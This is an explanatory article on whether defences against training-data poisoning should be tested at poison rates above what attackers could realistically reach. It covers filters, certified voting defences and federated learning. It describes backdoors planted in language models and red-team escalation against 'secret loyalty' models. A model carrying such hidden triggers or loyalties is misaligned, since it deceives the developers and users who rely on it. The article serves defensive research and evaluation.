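# Testing data-poisoning defences at poison rates above the realistic threat level

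## Data poisoning, its defences and the poison rate

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds harmful examples to the training set or alters existing ones, and the developer unknowingly trains on them. The earliest known case was a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). The problem has grown as training sets have become too large to check by hand. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) pointed to two widely used datasets whose samples often come from unknown sources, Open Images with about 9 million samples and Amazon Products with about 233 million.

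A spam filter, for example, learns from emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate", and its provider retrains it as new mail comes in. An attacker can poison this data by sending junk messages padded with many words that appear in ordinary correspondence. These messages enter the training data as spam, so the retrained filter treats the ordinary words as signs of spam. It then starts sending genuine mail to the junk folder, until it is useless. Researchers have built this attack, and NIST also records a related real attempt from around 2016, when senders flooded Gmail with millions of emails to teach its filter to let other malicious mail through.

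Padded spam degrades the filter's overall performance, and NIST calls such attacks availability poisoning. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify anyone wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. The attacker must first tamper with training images and then wear the shirt. The system works normally on photographs without the symbol, so a developer who measures its accuracy on ordinary test images finds nothing wrong. The same measurements usually reveal availability poisoning. Other attacks use no trigger and target a single input, such as a particular photograph the attacker wants the model to misclassify.

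Language models are vulnerable to both kinds of harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with a backdoor, so that they write normally until a trigger phrase appears and then produce gibberish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* reports a broader shift in behaviour. Models trained on a corpus in which medical misinformation had replaced a tiny part of the text were more likely to pass on medical errors.

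### Where a defence can act

A developer can defend against data poisoning before, during or after training. Filtering the data before training, known as data sanitisation, is based on the premise that poisoned examples usually differ in some way from the rest. One early method adds each candidate example to a training set and discards it if the model's accuracy drops. Filtering is attractive because it only has to be done once. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* that a developer can clean a dataset with the help of a small model that needs little compute, then train any other model on what remains.

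During training, the developer can limit the damage from poison that gets through. One family of methods splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each poisoned example is in only one part and can corrupt only one vote, so the developer can prove that an attacker with fewer than a certain number of examples cannot change the outcome. Other methods exclude the worst-fitted examples from the training calculation.

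After training, the developer can inspect the model for a backdoor. Some methods search for a small pattern that reliably pushes the model into one particular answer, on the theory that such a pattern is the trigger. Others train a second model to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which requires training thousands of practice models first. If the developer finds signs of a backdoor, they can try to remove it by pruning parts of the network or by training the model further on clean data.

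Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. They found that close to 60% of the defences work on the finished model and 33% work during training, while filtering before training is rare. They regret this imbalance because the attack has already been carried out by the time the model is finished.

The poison rate affects these defences in different ways. A filter works on the training data, so the rate directly determines the mix of bad and good examples it has to separate. A tool that inspects the finished model does not use the training data, so the poison rate affects it only through the strength of the backdoor that training produces.

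### What a detector looks at

Filters that pick out individual poisoned examples differ in the evidence they use. A pointwise detector scores each example by itself. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 papers, describes ONION, a method that looks for words whose removal makes a text more fluent. Many triggers are nonsense strings inserted at random, so the text reads better without them. ONION examines prompts, but a developer could score training texts in the same way. The score depends only on the text and a fixed measure of fluency, not on the other texts in the dataset.

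A contrast-based detector finds poison by how it differs from the other examples in the same dataset. Qi and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the defender trains a model on the suspect data, poison included, and records the network's internal representation of each training example, a list of numbers computed just before the output. If the network has learned the backdoor, the representations of triggered cat pictures labelled "dog" tend to lie apart from those of real dog pictures, because the network classifies the triggered pictures by the trigger rather than the animal. A clustering program separates the two groups, and the defender discards one of them. Activation Clustering does this directly. Spectral Signatures instead finds the direction in which the representations vary most and treats examples far out along it as suspect. Both methods need a visible difference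 between the groups, and Qi and colleagues note that this difference becomes fainter when the poison rate is low.

Some detectors fall between the two types. STRIP and RAP, also in the review by Fendley and colleagues, take one input at a time, add extra words to it and check whether the model's answer changes. If the input contains a trigger, the answer tends to stay the same because the trigger influences the model so strongly. The score is pointwise in form, but it comes from a model trained on the poisoned data, so it depends on how strongly that model learned the backdoor and therefore indirectly on the other poisoned examples. A useful test for any detector is whether one example's score would change if the rest of the dataset did.

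### Counting poison and counting errors

If an attacker controls M of the N examples in a training set, the poison count is M and the poison rate is M/N. The rate is the standard measure. Fendley et al. and Abad et al. both define it this way.

An attack's poison rate is separate from how well its examples are disguised, but the literature has sometimes conflated the two. Fendley and colleagues found that some authors call an attack "stealthy" when its examples are hard to recognise, and others when it uses few of them. Ten documents of random characters in a dataset of a million would be a very low poison rate, but a pointwise filter for fluency would easily catch them.

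Four further measures describe how well a defence works, and a small invented case shows how they relate. A dataset holds 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, which makes a poison rate of 1% and a poison count of 100. A detector goes through it with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

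The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 90 of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the flagged examples are clean, despite the low false positive rate, because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1. The true positive rate and the false positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, but precision uses both rows, so it depends on the mix of clean and poisoned examples as well as on the detector.

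If the developer deletes everything flagged, 9,712 examples remain and 10 of them are poisoned, so the poison rate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. The defence may still have failed, because ten poisoned examples could be enough for the attack to succeed.

The attack success rate is how often a trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted, so the developer has to train a model to measure it. For a backdoor in an image classifier, Qi and colleagues define it as the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, leaving out inputs that already belong to that class. If 1,000 test photographs from other classes carry the trigger and the model assigns 860 of them to the attacker's class, the rate is 86%. For attacks on a single chosen input, researchers repeat the whole attack many times with different targets and count the attempts that succeed.

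Attack success has to be measured differently in language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, and counted the triggered texts in which it switched. For the gibberish backdoor they measured perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a success. Because definitions vary, it is unwise to compare attack success rates from different papers without checking how each paper defines success. A filter's detection rate also doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. A filter with a true positive rate of 90% can still let through enough poison to create a working backdoor, while one that catches only half of the poison can be enough to stop an attack that was barely succeeding without it.

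### One percentage, several units

A poison rate needs a stated unit, because the share of documents that are poisoned can differ from the share of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. If 10 of 1,000 documents are poisoned, the poison rate is 1% of documents. If the clean documents average 500 tokens and each poisoned one has 2,000, the attacker controls about 3.9% of the tokens. If each poisoned document has only 100 tokens, the attacker controls about 0.2%.

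Published figures use both units. In their main experiments, Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in total. That was 0.00016% of the training tokens for their largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% for their smallest. These percentages include some harmless text, since the poisoned documents begin with an ordinary passage before the trigger and the gibberish. The medical study's rate, also measured in tokens, was 0.001%. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as much text as Souly and colleagues planted.

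For image classifiers, the ambiguity is often whether the poison rate is a share of the whole dataset or of one class. One test by Schwarzschild and colleagues uses 2,500 images, 250 in each of ten classes, with 25 poisoned images all from one class. The poison rate is 1% of the dataset and 10% of that class. For a detector that clusters each class separately, the relevant rate is 10%. With 1,000 equally large classes, 10% of one class would be only 0.01% of the dataset.

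In federated learning, the poison rate is a share of clients. Clients are participants who keep their data to themselves and send updates to a central server, which combines the updates into a shared model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) describes how an attacker who controls some of the clients instructs them to send poisoned updates. In *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), a rate of 5% can mean 179 fake clients added to 3,400 honest ones, or 170 compromised clients among 3,400 existing ones. Neither figure gives the number of training examples behind the poisoned updates. A compromised client can also alter its update directly, without any poisoned examples, so 5% of clients and 5% of examples are different kinds of quantity. When an attacker tampers with the training procedure itself, Fendley and colleagues instead count the share of training steps that the attacker controls.

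### What a percentage leaves out

Even with the unit fixed, a percentage is an incomplete account of an attack. Work on poisoning before 2021 measured an attacker's budget as a share of the training data, and it tested attacks on datasets of different sizes. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined whether the share was enough to make results comparable. They took four attacks on image classifiers and held the poison rate at 1% of images. The training set grew from 500 images with 5 poisoned to 50,000 with 500 poisoned, the latter being the full training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The attack success rates, rounded, came out as follows:

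| Attack | 5 of 500 | 100 of 10,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (one chosen image) | 46% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (one chosen image) | 100% | 82% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 4% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 55% | 53% |

On the smallest dataset, the convex polytope attack always succeeded, while the clean-label backdoor, which leaves the poisoned images correctly labelled, almost never did. On the largest, the clean-label backdoor succeeded more often than the convex polytope attack. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed near zero up to 200 poisoned images in 20,000, then rose to 30% at 300, 68% at 400 and 92% at 500. The standard errors were roughly four to seven percentage points, so chance cannot explain differences this large.

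Each attack ran under the conditions of its original paper, with its own network and training method, and these differences could explain part of the contrast between attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore reran the attacks under common conditions. All four became much weaker, with no success rate above 33%, and the two backdoor attacks never exceeded 10%. As the dataset grew, the convex polytope attack's success rate still rose from 19% to 33% and then fell to 4%. The evidence from this second round is weaker, but it also suggests that using the same poison percentage is not enough to make experiments on different datasets comparable.

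The benchmark tested attacks, but its result also matters for judging defences. Under the original conditions, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 4% of the time when 1% of a 10,000-image dataset was poisoned. A defence that reported a 4% attack success rate in that setting would have stopped nothing. With 500 poisoned images in 50,000, the same 4% would be a real achievement, because the attack succeeds nine times in ten without a defence.

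The benchmark increased the numbers of poisoned and clean images together, so it could not show which of the two caused the changes. Souly and colleagues later separated them for language models by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the clean data grew more than twentyfold. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. For these backdoors, the poison count predicts success far better than the poison rate does. That cannot hold for every attack, because the convex polytope attack became less successful while its poison count rose a hundredfold. An evaluation that reports the poison rate, the poison count and the dataset size at least lets readers see which comparison it makes.

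Evaluations of defences often use far more poison than an attacker could place. The realistic rate is the poison rate that an attacker with a stated kind of access, such as the ability to edit some public web pages, could reach in practice. A high-rate test evaluates a defence above that rate. For example, a filter might find 90% of the poison when 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, while the attacker the developer fears could place only ten. The result might overstate how well the filter would work against that attacker, because NIST reports that data sanitisation does better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data. For another sort of defence, such as the voting method, a high-rate test might understate performance, because a thousand poisoned examples are much harder to withstand than ten. What can a developer infer about a defence at a realistic rate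 from its result at a much higher one?

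## The case for testing above the realistic rate

Four arguments favour testing a defence with more poison than an attacker could realistically place. Two concern what the result implies about other poison rates, and two concern measurement quality. Each depends on a premise that holds for only some defences.

### A defence that fails on plentiful poison will fail on rare poison

Suppose 20% of the examples in a dataset are poisoned, and a filter flags almost none of the poisoned examples. A researcher might conclude that the filter would also miss the poison at a rate of 0.1%, and skip further tests. This conclusion assumes that the filter's true positive rate is no higher at 0.1% than at 20%.

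Testing above the realistic rate relies on the premise that a defence does no better at a low poison rate than at a high one. This always holds for a pointwise detector with a fixed threshold, because its expected true positive rate is the same at 20% and at 0.1%. It usually holds for contrast-based detectors too, because a small group of poisoned examples is harder to tell from the rest, although only experiments at several rates can confirm this for a given detector. Very high rates are an exception. Some clustering methods assume that poison is the minority and discard the smaller of two groups. If 60% of a class is poisoned, such a method discards the clean examples and keeps the poison, yet it might work well at 10%. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) uses a fully poisoned dataset by default, which leaves no clean examples to form a contrast.

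The case for high-rate testing is weakest when "fail" means that the attack succeeded. For example, a filter might remove 90% of the poison at every rate, while a backdoor needs 50 poisoned examples to work. If the attacker places 1,000 examples, 100 get through and the attack succeeds, but if they place 100, only ten get through and it fails. The defence fails only at the high rate, even though the filter detects poison equally well at both. The defences that Abad and colleagues tested likewise became less robust as the poison rate rose, though not in proportion to it. A failed high-rate test is therefore good evidence against a detector if the researcher measures the true positive rate, but much weaker evidence against a defence if they measure attack success.

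### The attacker may place more poison than expected

An estimate of the realistic rate can be wrong or go out of date. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* that in many settings there is no known limit on the number of poisoned examples. An attacker can keep posting more of them online if a developer collects training data from the internet, or pose as many users if users contribute the data. A defence that works only up to the estimated rate may not stop an attacker who exceeds it, so a cautious developer will want a margin.

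That margin is useful only if a defence that passes at a high poison rate also passes at every lower rate. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 10, but a contrast-based detector may find a thousand poisoned examples and miss ten. An attacker who could poison 5% of a dataset can choose to poison only 0.01%, and has good reason to if the smaller amount is enough and harder to detect.

The case for a margin also conflicts with the argument from failure. Researchers who reject a defence because it failed at a high poison rate must assume that low rates are at least as hard for it, while those who accept a defence because it passed at a high rate must assume that high rates are at least as hard as low ones. On any one measure, both assumptions hold only if the defence performs equally well at every rate. For other defences, researchers have to decide in advance whether a high-rate test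 could justify rejecting the defence or accepting it.

### Escalating until the attack succeeds

An explicit plan for testing beyond the expected attacker appears in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research group published in January as a rough note for feedback. It concerns secret loyalties, meaning hidden dispositions in a model to advance the interests of a particular person or group. In the proposed experiments, a red team tries to plant harmful behaviour through poisoned data and a blue team tries to detect or remove it. The red team wins if its model escapes detection and then misbehaves in use. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

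1. The researchers give the blue team the protections of a well-secured company: a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits of the trained model, and safeguards against anyone swapping it for another.
2. The blue team sets up the best available filters and audits, then freezes them.
3. The red team attacks. If it fails, the researchers widen its powers until it succeeds. They may let it insert large quantities of poisoned data at any point in training, refine its attack against the frozen defences, or inspect the model's internals midway through training.
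4. When an attack succeeds, the red team freezes it and the blue team improves its defences. If the blue team wins reliably again, the red team looks for a new attack.
5. If the blue team cannot recover, the researchers widen its powers as well, for example by keeping its methods secret from the red team.

Testing above the realistic poison rate is useful when the defence would otherwise win every round, because researchers cannot tell from wins alone how close the attacker came to succeeding. Forethought recommends it for companies that track their training data. For companies that do not, the red team starts from a much stronger position, and an appendix advises researchers to "probably skip this step".

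The procedure can find an amount of poison at which a defence breaks, but a defence repaired at that point may not work against less. A blue team that practises against a fixed attack with plentiful poison could settle on a detector for large clusters, which would be useless against a few scattered examples. Increasing several of the attacker's powers at once would also hide whether the amount of poison caused the defence to fail. Researchers could avoid both problems by changing one power at a time and repeating the attack with less poison after each repair. They would also need to test the repaired defence on clean data. As Forethought notes, most training runs will contain no poison, so false alarms matter.

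A more general argument for artificial tests appears in the comments under *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), which Kwon and nine co-authors posted on the forum LessWrong in May. A reader objected that the work seemed very "dual use", meaning that it could help attackers as well as defenders. One author, not speaking for the others, replied that researchers could build and study prototypes of secretly loyal models without publishing how they made them. The author wanted defences to be mature before such attacks arise in the real world, and knew no better way to do this than "artificially stress-testing them". The exchange was about whether to build these prototypes at all, so it supports testing against attacks that have not yet happened but gives no particular reason to use a high poison rate.

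### A handful of poisoned examples measures very little

At a realistic poison rate, a test dataset may contain too few poisoned examples to estimate a defence's true positive rate. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, five are poisoned at a rate of 0.05% and 500 at 5%. The table gives exact binomial 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true positive rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| Poisoned examples | Flagged | Measured true positive rate | 95% confidence interval |
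|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 28% to 99.5% |
| 500 | 400 | 80% | 76% to 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 100% | 99.3% to 100% |

With five poisoned examples, a detector that scores 80% could miss most poison or almost none. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, since a detector that catches half of all poison would catch all five about 3% of the time.

Researchers can often get a larger sample of poisoned examples without raising the poison rate, contrary to the argument's premise. They can put 500 poisoned examples into a dataset of a million, which keeps the rate at 0.05%. They can also prepare 100 datasets of 10,000, put five different poisoned examples into each and pool the results. To test a pointwise detector with a fixed threshold, they can score 500 poisoned examples without adding them to a dataset.

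The compute required is a stronger reason for testing at a high rate. Many contrast-based detectors require the defender to train a model on the suspect data, so testing on 100 datasets takes 100 training runs. That may be practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Testing on one dataset with 500 poisoned examples takes only one run and gives a precise estimate of the true positive rate at a 5% poison rate, but the true positive rate at 0.05% remains unknown.

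Even at 5%, the estimate may be less precise than it appears, because the intervals in the table assume that the detector catches or misses each example independently. A clustering method often finds the whole poisoned group or none of it, so 500 examples in one dataset may be little better than a single observation. Repeating the test with new datasets would show how much the result varies at any poison rate.

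### A weak attack can flatter a defence

When an attack barely works, as with the clean-label backdoor on the smaller datasets tested by Schwarzschild and colleagues, almost any defence appears to stop it. Raising the poison rate can make the attack strong enough for a meaningful test. For this reason, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), a study of poisoning against malware detectors, tested six defences at the highest poison rates in its experiments, where the attack's effects were stable.

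This argument holds only if more poison makes the attack stronger and the researcher has no better way to strengthen it. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) casts doubt on the first condition by observing that attacks seem to fail when the poison rate is too low or too high. A researcher who raises the rate too far could therefore end up with another weak attack.

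As for the second condition, the choice of target can matter as much as the amount of poison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that some test samples are much easier to poison than others, and that measurements on a clean model can predict which ones. They argue that researchers should judge attacks on the hardest samples. The corresponding test for a defence would use the easiest samples, where an attack can succeed with little poison. Enlarging the dataset may also help, since it raises the poison count at the same low rate. That works for attacks that depend on the count, but Draganov and colleagues found that the success of theirs depended on the percentage.

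Whichever method a researcher chooses, they also need to run the attack without the defence and report how often it succeeds. That baseline shows whether the attack is weak at any poison rate, so the risk that a weak attack will make the defence look better than it is does not alone justify a high rate. A high rate becomes necessary only if no attack works at the realistic rate. In that case, the weakness of the attacks is useful information for the developer, at least until someone devises a better attack.

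### The precedent in robust statistics

Statisticians have long studied how much harm bad data can do to an estimate. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) traces this field, robust statistics, to Huber's work in 1964 and Hampel's in 1968. The field has two classical measures, one for heavy contamination and one for very light contamination.

An estimator's breakdown point on a finite dataset is the smallest share of the values that an adversary must change to push the estimate as far off as they like. For example, the eleven whole numbers from 10 to 20 have a mean and median of 15. Changing the 20 to 1,000 raises the mean to about 104 but leaves the median at 15, and a larger number would raise the mean further, without limit. An adversary can shift the median by replacing the lowest values with enormous ones, since each replacement moves the middle up by one place.

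| Values changed | Largest possible shift in the mean | Largest possible shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | unlimited | 1 |
| 3 of 11 | unlimited | 3 |
| 5 of 11 | unlimited | 5 |
| 6 of 11 | unlimited | unlimited |

With 11 values, the breakdown point is 1/11 for the mean and 6/11 for the median. In larger datasets these shares approach zero and one half, which is why *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) states that one bad value is enough to invalidate a mean, while invalidating a median takes 50% of the data.

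The influence function measures an estimator's response to a tiny amount of contamination at one chosen value. If T is the estimator, F the distribution of the clean data, x the contaminating value and ε its share of the data, then

IF(x) = the limit, as ε approaches zero, of [T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F)] / ε

where Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x. The numerator is the shift that the contamination causes, and dividing by ε gives the shift per unit of contamination. For the mean, the result is x minus the clean mean, so a more extreme value always does more harm. For the median it has a ceiling. The next table assumes clean data that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 15 and standard deviation 3. It uses the influence function to estimate the effect of 0.1% contamination.

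| Contaminating value | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.004 |

The median has a much better breakdown point than the mean, but the contamination at 16 moves the median almost four times as far. An estimator can therefore withstand far more contamination than another and still be more sensitive to a trace of plausible-looking data. The same could be true of defences against poisoning. Like the breakdown point, a high-rate test measures how much poison a defence can survive, but a developer who expects a handful of inconspicuous examples needs a measure closer to the influence function.

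Neither measure can replace the other. The influence function gives a simple approximation in which doubling a small contamination doubles the shift, but only up to a certain level. *The Derivative of Influence Function, Location Breakdown Point, Group Leverage* (2016) recounts Rousseeuw and Leroy's analogy of a stone hanging from a beam fixed at one end. The beam bends in proportion to the stone's weight until the stone becomes too heavy.

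Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical breakdown point "very pessimistic" because it describes worst cases in which an estimate goes wrong without limit. They instead measure the smallest share of the data that an adversary must change to shift an estimate by a stated amount. In the example of eleven measurements, shifting the median by 3 requires changing three values, or 27% of the data, while unlimited error requires changing 55%. They also calculate the largest possible shift at each level of contamination, as in the median column of the first table. A developer could set a similar threshold for a poisoning defence, such as the poison rate at which attack success first exceeds 5%. This would be more informative than the rate at which the defence collapses, because real harm could begin at a much lower rate.

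### Defences that state their tolerance

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* ends its discussion of poison rates with the question of how high a rate a defence can make harmless. Certified defences answer a version of this question with a proof that no attack within a stated budget, usually a number of poisoned examples, can change a given prediction.

In the voting method, the number of poisoned examples a certificate covers depends on the size of the majority. Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on a photograph, and 70 answer "cat" while 30 answer "dog". Each added poisoned example can change at most one vote, so 19 of them could at worst reduce the majority to 51 against 49, and "cat" would still win. Twenty could produce a tie. The certificate for this photograph therefore covers 19 poisoned examples, and one for a photograph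 with a narrower majority would cover fewer.

A certificate is a sounder basis for a safety margin than a high-rate test. A test shows how a defence performed against one attack at one rate, while a certificate covers every attack that uses up to the stated number of poisoned examples. A developer who expects at most ten poisoned examples and has a certificate for 19 can be sure that poisoning won't change the prediction, even if the true number is as high as 19. The certificate doesn't cover larger attacks, which may or may not change the prediction depending on how well the poisoned examples are chosen. A high-rate test is one way to find out whether a particular larger attack would succeed.

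The tolerated counts are often small. Wang and Feizi give the example that existing defences may withstand poisoning of only 0.1% of the dataset, which protects poorly against an attacker who can keep adding more. They therefore measure their own defence's tolerance by how long an attack has lasted. The developer trains a new model in each period, using only recent data, and takes a vote among the latest models. An attack that began three months ago cannot have affected models trained before then, however many examples the attacker has added since. If the developer trains one model a month and ten of the latest twelve give the correct answer, that answer still wins by seven votes to five after the attacker corrupts the three newest.

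This guarantee requires reliable dates, because an attacker who could backdate poisoned examples could reach the older models too. It also requires estimating how long an attack could continue before someone notices, instead of how much poison an attacker can place. For data from the open web, the duration may be no easier to estimate.

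## The case for testing at the realistic rate

The opposing view is that researchers should first work out how much poison an attacker could place in practice, and then test the defence at that rate. Results from much higher rates can overstate the danger if the attack works only at rates no attacker could reach. They can also overstate safety if a detector works only when poison is abundant. A developer who trusts these results may spend money defending against an impractical attack, or rely on a filter that misses realistic ones.

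Surveys of the field support the complaint. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) describes an attack on neural networks that assumed the attacker controlled almost the entire training set, and remarks that success under those conditions is hardly surprising. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed AI practitioners about their data and who can access it, and concluded that research on poisoning and backdoors assumes the attacker can alter an impractically large share of the training data. Both papers criticise attack research, but the problem extends to defences because researchers usually test them against published attacks at the published rates. The most detailed evidence comes from federated learning, where the poison rate is a share of clients and researchers have tried to estimate what each client would cost an attacker.

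### How clients train a shared model

Google uses federated learning to train the model that predicts the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard. In each round of training, the server selects a new set of clients and sends them the current shared model. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model. It never receives the clients' data, so it cannot filter that data and has to look for signs of poisoning in the updates.

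Deployments are either cross-device or cross-silo. In cross-device learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and only a small fraction take part in any round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

### The price of a compromised client

The criticism of high rates in federated learning goes back to *Back to the Drawing Board*, which concerns attacks that lower a shared model's general accuracy, a form of availability poisoning. Earlier work on these attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20–50% of the clients, usually in simulations with 50 to 100 clients. Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling even 25% of its clients would mean controlling 250 million phones.

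An attacker who wants to alter updates directly has to take control of each device. They could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, pay for access to a network of hijacked devices, or hijack a popular app. They would also have to evade anti-malware services and keep paying engineers to follow changes in the target app. Buying 250 million phones, or 25% of Gboard's installations, would cost more than $6 billion, while buying 100,000, or 0.01%, would cost $2.5 million. *Back to the Drawing Board* adds that anyone with this much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of devices, but would probably also control the server, so a defence that runs on the server would not help.

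On this reasoning, the practical limit is about 0.01% of clients for model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the updates themselves. The limit is higher for data poisoning, about 0.1%, because the attacker only tampers with the data on a device and so needs less access. Both numbers come from earlier surveys and discussions among federated-learning experts rather than from any count of compromised phones.

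### Accuracy at practical shares

The researchers simulated cross-device learning on three datasets. They divided FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. They began with a server that had no defence and averaged the clients' updates. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
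|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning did little harm, but model poisoning caused losses of nine or ten percentage points on two of the datasets, which is a lot for a system the paper calls highly robust. The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives a loss of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

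Earlier papers had claimed that a single compromised client could stop a plain averaging server from learning at all. The result here is milder mainly because the server selects clients at random. In the FEMNIST simulation, it picked 50 clients per round for 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, a round has about a 0.5% chance of including one, so the attacker can act in two or three of the 500 rounds. At 0.1%, the attacker can act in about 24 rounds. At 25%, an average round includes 12 or 13 compromised clients.

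The researchers measured the highest accuracy the model reached during training, which also favours the undefended server. They note that under plain averaging, one compromised client that alters its update can prevent all further learning. That peak may therefore come largely from the rounds before the attacker first took part, and a developer who deployed the final model could get much lower accuracy.

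The evidence is stronger for servers with a simple defence. Norm-bounding shrinks any update that exceeds a fixed size. Multi-krum selects updates that lie close to the others and averages only those. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values that clients submit for each model parameter and averages the rest. With any of the three, the best available attacks reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point at the practical shares of compromised clients. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. When the strongest model-poisoning attacks ran for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than five points under norm-bounding.

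Data poisoning became effective against norm-bounding only at higher shares of malicious clients, such as 10%. On FEMNIST at 10%, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm-bounding did, although in theory it tolerates up to 25%. *XFED* (2026) reports results at shares closer to those in the older literature. In a simulation with 10,000 clients and the Purchase data, a new attack on a defence called SignGuard had an impact score of 22 when 5% of clients were malicious and 73 when 20% were, and at 20% the model was nearly unusable. A researcher who saw only the result at 20% would conclude that federated learning needs much stronger protection than norm-bounding, which would seem sufficient from the results at 0.1% alone.

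Stronger defences can reduce accuracy or require more computation. With 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, a model trained with Krum, the stricter method on which Multi-krum is based, was only 46.9% accurate, against 86.6% with either plain averaging or norm-bounding. Krum thus loses about 40 percentage points of accuracy to guard against an attack that lowered an undefended server's accuracy by less than four. Multi-krum is much more accurate, at 86.2%, but it compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients. If the practical shares are right, researchers developing increasingly elaborate defences of this kind have been working on a problem that few operators have.

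That conclusion applies only to attacks on general accuracy. *Back to the Drawing Board* notes that simply mislabelling data can plant a backdoor in a federated system with state-of-the-art defences, though it does not affect the overall accuracy of even an undefended one. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour on only a few inputs, so the updates that carry it can look much more like those from honest clients. The reassuring results at the practical shares do not carry over to backdoors, even though those shares may be just as low.

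### A later study draws the line elsewhere

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, extended the criticism to backdoors. They object to shares of 20–50% and to a less visible assumption in many attack papers, that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round. By their calculation, if the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. An experiment that places four attackers in every round gives the attacker much more power than its stated share of clients suggests. Experiments also overstate the attacker's power when the attack needs one client to take part in five rounds in a row, which has a probability of 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.001%.

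Their own experiments used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round and 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the clients malicious. The server had no defences. They ran up to six backdoor attacks on each of six datasets of images, text, and tables of shopping or hospital records. In their "ideal" setting, all clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In their "practical" setting, these varied from client to client, and some updates never arrived. The researchers averaged the attack success rate over the last tenth of training, because a backdoor that works in one round may have faded by the next.

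In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. Results in the practical setting were much more uneven. Only one of the four attacks on the hospital records remained consistently effective. On the shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, which an operator would notice. Several attacks on the CIFAR-10 images and on both text datasets still worked well. More malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

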